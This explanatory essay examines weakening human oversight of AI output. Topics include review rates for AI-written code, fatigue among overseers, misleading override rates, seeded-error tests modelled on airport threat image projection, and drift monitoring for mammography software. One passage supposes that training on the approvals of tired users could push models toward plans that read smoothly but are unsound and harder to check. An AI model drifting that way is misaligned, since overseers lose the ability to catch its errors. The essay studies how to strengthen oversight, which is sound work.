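*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to help double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year.

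By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month on average, up from 21.2 in early 2025. More people were also submitting them, so the total had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes, up from 19%.

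For every 100 changes in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Nine times as many changes as before went through without a person looking at them, even though people were writing more reviews with comments.

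Yet the usual warning signs changed little. The share of changes that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the remaining review works. The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality once approval has become easier to get. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem after the change is in the product. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Careful reviewers stop 30, and users later notice 10 of the other 20, which are then reverted. Hurried reviewers stop only 15. If the 15 extra faults that get through are slow to cause trouble, there may still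 be only 10 reverts so far, but 25 faults remain in the product instead of 10.

The flat rates also have more reassuring explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that stopped may never have caught many. The company could find out by having experienced developers examine a random sample of merged changes, some with human review and some without, closely enough to count the faults. He and his colleagues list defects, outages and the difficulty of maintaining the code among the things their measures don't cover. Their company had also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its doubling of output is better treated as possible than as typical.

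Other records show that review rates depend heavily on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for most of it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But their rate had been only about 50% at the start of 2024, before such tools were in use.

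*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Ideally, their changes would get more scrutiny, since they probably know the code least well.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Reviewers' loss of practice and the growing volume of work they have to review may reinforce each other. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is happening with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and occasionally stop to ask for approval. Their position paper is based on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

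They begin by arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than the person approving its steps can read them, and after dozens of requests she stops paying close attention. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it and loses track of what is going on. She is then least prepared for the rare case in which she is most needed.

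They add that training could make matters worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If a tired user approves any plan that reads smoothly, training on her approvals will favour smooth plans over sound ones, and the next version will be harder to check. They present this as a risk, not an observation.

The early steps of the argument are well supported. Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial operators in 1983, and the software companies' records fit the claim about volume. The claim about lasting damage is less secure. Much of the research behind it concerns people who used AI to write or to diagnose, not people who spent months supervising agents, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts. Even for doctors, the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills decline. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and searches,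 while a developer whose agent writes the entire change gives up far more of the work. The developer's skills could fade faster, but to show this, researchers would have to spend many months testing how well such developers work without AI, alongside others who had kept writing code themselves.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it is running. This shows that adapting may be harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Their response to proposals to rely on clearer explanations and better logs is more convincing. They agree that these tools help, but argue that they can't make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

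One approach is for employers to schedule work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks, choose overseers who don't benefit when an output is approved, and plant known errors in the AI agent's work. An advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on overseers noticing their own tiredness.

Some of their other proposals track behaviour, such as whether reviewers take less and less time while approving just as much. They warn that an employer could turn this into surveillance, and that people adjust to whatever their employer measures. For example, a radiologist who knows that the hospital times her reviews can leave an image open without looking at it.

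### Why an override rate misleads

The easiest behaviour to count is how often a reviewer overrides the machine, but this doesn't measure whether the reviewer catches errors. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20. One could correct all 20 errors while the other misses every error and changes 20 correct outputs into wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
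|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Right outputs kept | 980 of 980 (100%) | 960 of 980 (98%) |
| Errors at the end | 0 | 40 |

The override rate is the same for both, although one removes every error and the other doubles their number. The two rates that matter are the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, *c*, and the share of right outputs that she keeps, *k*. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and she gets the answer right whenever she overrides a wrong one, then

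override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*)

errors at the end = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*).

A manager can't tell from the override rate alone how well reviewers are catching errors. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the software may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewer may be correcting half as many of its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a decline in disagreement as a sign that reviewers are deferring to the software, but a decline by itself could equally mean that the software has improved.

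Tests of reviewers need to measure both the share of wrong outputs they correct and the share of right outputs they keep. When 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who corrects all of them and keeps 98% of the right ones still leaves about as many errors as she found, because she introduces errors into the other 2% of right outputs.

To test whether reviewers catch errors, a manager has to know which outputs were wrong. Patients' later diagnoses reveal some of them, but often a year or more too late. A second reader could examine a random sample without seeing the first decision, but would have to read a great many cases when errors are rare.

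### Planted weapons at the airport

Airport security had this problem long before hospitals did. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a real bomb, so managers can rarely tell from ordinary work whether a screener would recognise one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the system superimposes a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

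The screener clears the bag or sends it for a search, and the system records her decision. If she spots the threat, the system tells her at once that the image was planted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes four possible outcomes, since a screener can stop or clear a bag that is either dangerous or harmless. Planted threats test only how she handles dangerous bags. The airport also has to count her needless searches to learn how often she stops harmless ones.

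When a reviewer is checking a machine's output, the equivalent of a planted threat is a seeded error. A screening service could seed errors in the machine output that its radiologists check.

- It collects old mammograms on which the software missed a cancer that doctors later confirmed, and others on which it marked something harmless.
- It slips one into the radiologist's queue from time to time under an invented name, with the software's original wrong output beside it.
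- She reads it like any other case. When she signs, the system stops the report, tells her that the case was a test and shows her the right answer.
- It scores missed cancers and false marks separately, since people who check for one kind of error often overlook the other.

Using old cases avoids most of the danger that led AESIA to reject deliberate errors in live use, because the service never alters the output for a waiting patient. The service must still make sure that no test report can reach a real patient's file. It should also include old cases that the software got right, so that a radiologist can't get a perfect score by distrusting everything.

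### What 70 out of 100 means

Suppose a radiologist catches 70 of 100 seeded errors. Her true catch rate is probably near 70%, but she might have had an easy set or a lucky month. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

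If a reviewer catches 70 out of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from about 60% to 78%. A hospital whose standard is 75% can't yet say that she falls short.

| Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

A test with 20 seeded errors can identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it can't reliably detect smaller differences in skill. Ranking reviewers is risky even with 100 seeded errors. If ten radiologists all have a true detection rate of 70%, chance alone will typically spread their scores from about 63% to 77%, and a manager who sends the lowest scorer for retraining is responding to chance. It is better to treat a low score as a reason to test the radiologist again and look at her caseload. If all ten score badly, the cause is probably the pace of work, the display or the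 training.

### Where seeded errors fall short

Seeded errors may not look like real ones. A gun superimposed on a baggage X-ray might lie at an angle that would be impossible in a packed bag, and an old mammogram reused as a test may be slightly grainier than the others or have no earlier scans on file. A radiologist who learns to recognise such signs will score well on the seeded cases without getting better at finding cancer.

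Planted errors may also be the wrong kind. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues caught 82% of simple slips but only 31% of the errors that took specialist knowledge to spot. A firm with similar reviewers that planted only simple slips would measure a catch rate of 82%. If 70% of the machine's real mistakes took specialist knowledge to spot and the rest were simple slips, the reviewers would catch only about 46% of them. Real past mistakes are therefore better to plant than invented ones, but they still can't represent types of failure that nobody has discovered yet.

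Adding many seeds probably makes a radiologist's score overstate what she would catch without them, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Suppose she reads 300 mammograms a day and the service adds one cancer left unmarked by the software for every 100. Collecting 100 seeds takes about 33 working days, in which she reads some 10,000 real mammograms. If the software leaves six real cancers unmarked among those, she sees 106 unmarked cancers instead of 6, nearly 18 times as many.

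With one seed in every 1,000 mammograms, the test would be closer to ordinary work, but one radiologist would take about a year and a half to read 100 seeds. The service could instead pool results from ten radiologists and get a fairly precise figure for the group in seven weeks.

The extra targets may also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding test targets to laboratory searches helped people find rare targets. It also examines whether this works for targets that look different from the tests and whether it depends on feedback. If the benefit carries over to radiology, a service should keep seeding permanently, because the score measures how radiologists perform when they expect to be tested. It should also watch for needless recalls, which may rise when radiologists expect more cancers.

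### Faults that no single reviewer can see

A good score on seeded errors shows that a reviewer can catch known mistakes, but the software may no longer make the same mistakes as last year. Software can drift, meaning that it gradually gets worse without any change to its code, for instance because the hospital buys new scanners or starts to screen younger women.

One radiologist has little chance of noticing a modest rise in the software's miss rate. Among 10,000 mammograms with 60 cancers, software that misses 10% of cancers leaves 6 unmarked. If its miss rate rises to 15%, it leaves 9, and even if she found all the unmarked cancers, the difference of three could easily be chance. A regional service with 200,000 mammograms would see the number rise from 120 to 180, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, most physicians overlooked even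 a total collapse in the AI's performance. They therefore suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, using tools that track changes in how common a finding is and changes in particular groups of patients.

Hospitals don't always do this. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when independent researchers tested it. In pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not revealed that its risk estimates had become unreliable.

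Counting missed cancers is slow, but a service can see the same day what share of mammograms the software marks. If the software normally marks 10%, it should mark about 100 of the 1,000 images a scanner produces each week, and the number will rarely fall below 80 or rise above 120 by chance. A week with 140 marked images needs an explanation, which may be a scanner fault or a new clinic sending older women, who have more cancers. The service still needs the slower count, because the software may miss more cancers while marking just as many harmless spots, which would leave the share almost unchanged.

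Checks should cover each scanner and each group of patients separately. Suppose the software's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, but only on a new scanner that takes 5% of the images. The overall rate would rise only from 10% to 11%, which is easy to overlook.

The radiologist should report anything odd, such as marks that keep appearing on a fold of skin, and reporting it should take her only seconds. The hospital has to link her reports to the figures for each scanner. It should also name someone with the authority to suspend the software and agree beforehand what will trigger a suspension, because on a busy day there will always be a reason to wait. The provider can see patterns that no single hospital can, such as a jump in the number of marks at three hospitals after the same scanner update. It should find the cause, warn every other customer and test the repair. It can see these patterns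 only if hospitals send it their figures, so the contract should require them to do so, with patients' identities removed.

Suspending the software is realistic only if the hospital can manage without it. A service that used AI to cut readings from 20,000 to 11,000 would have to find radiologists for the other 9,000, perhaps by the next morning, and those radiologists would need to have read mammograms without AI recently enough to do it well.
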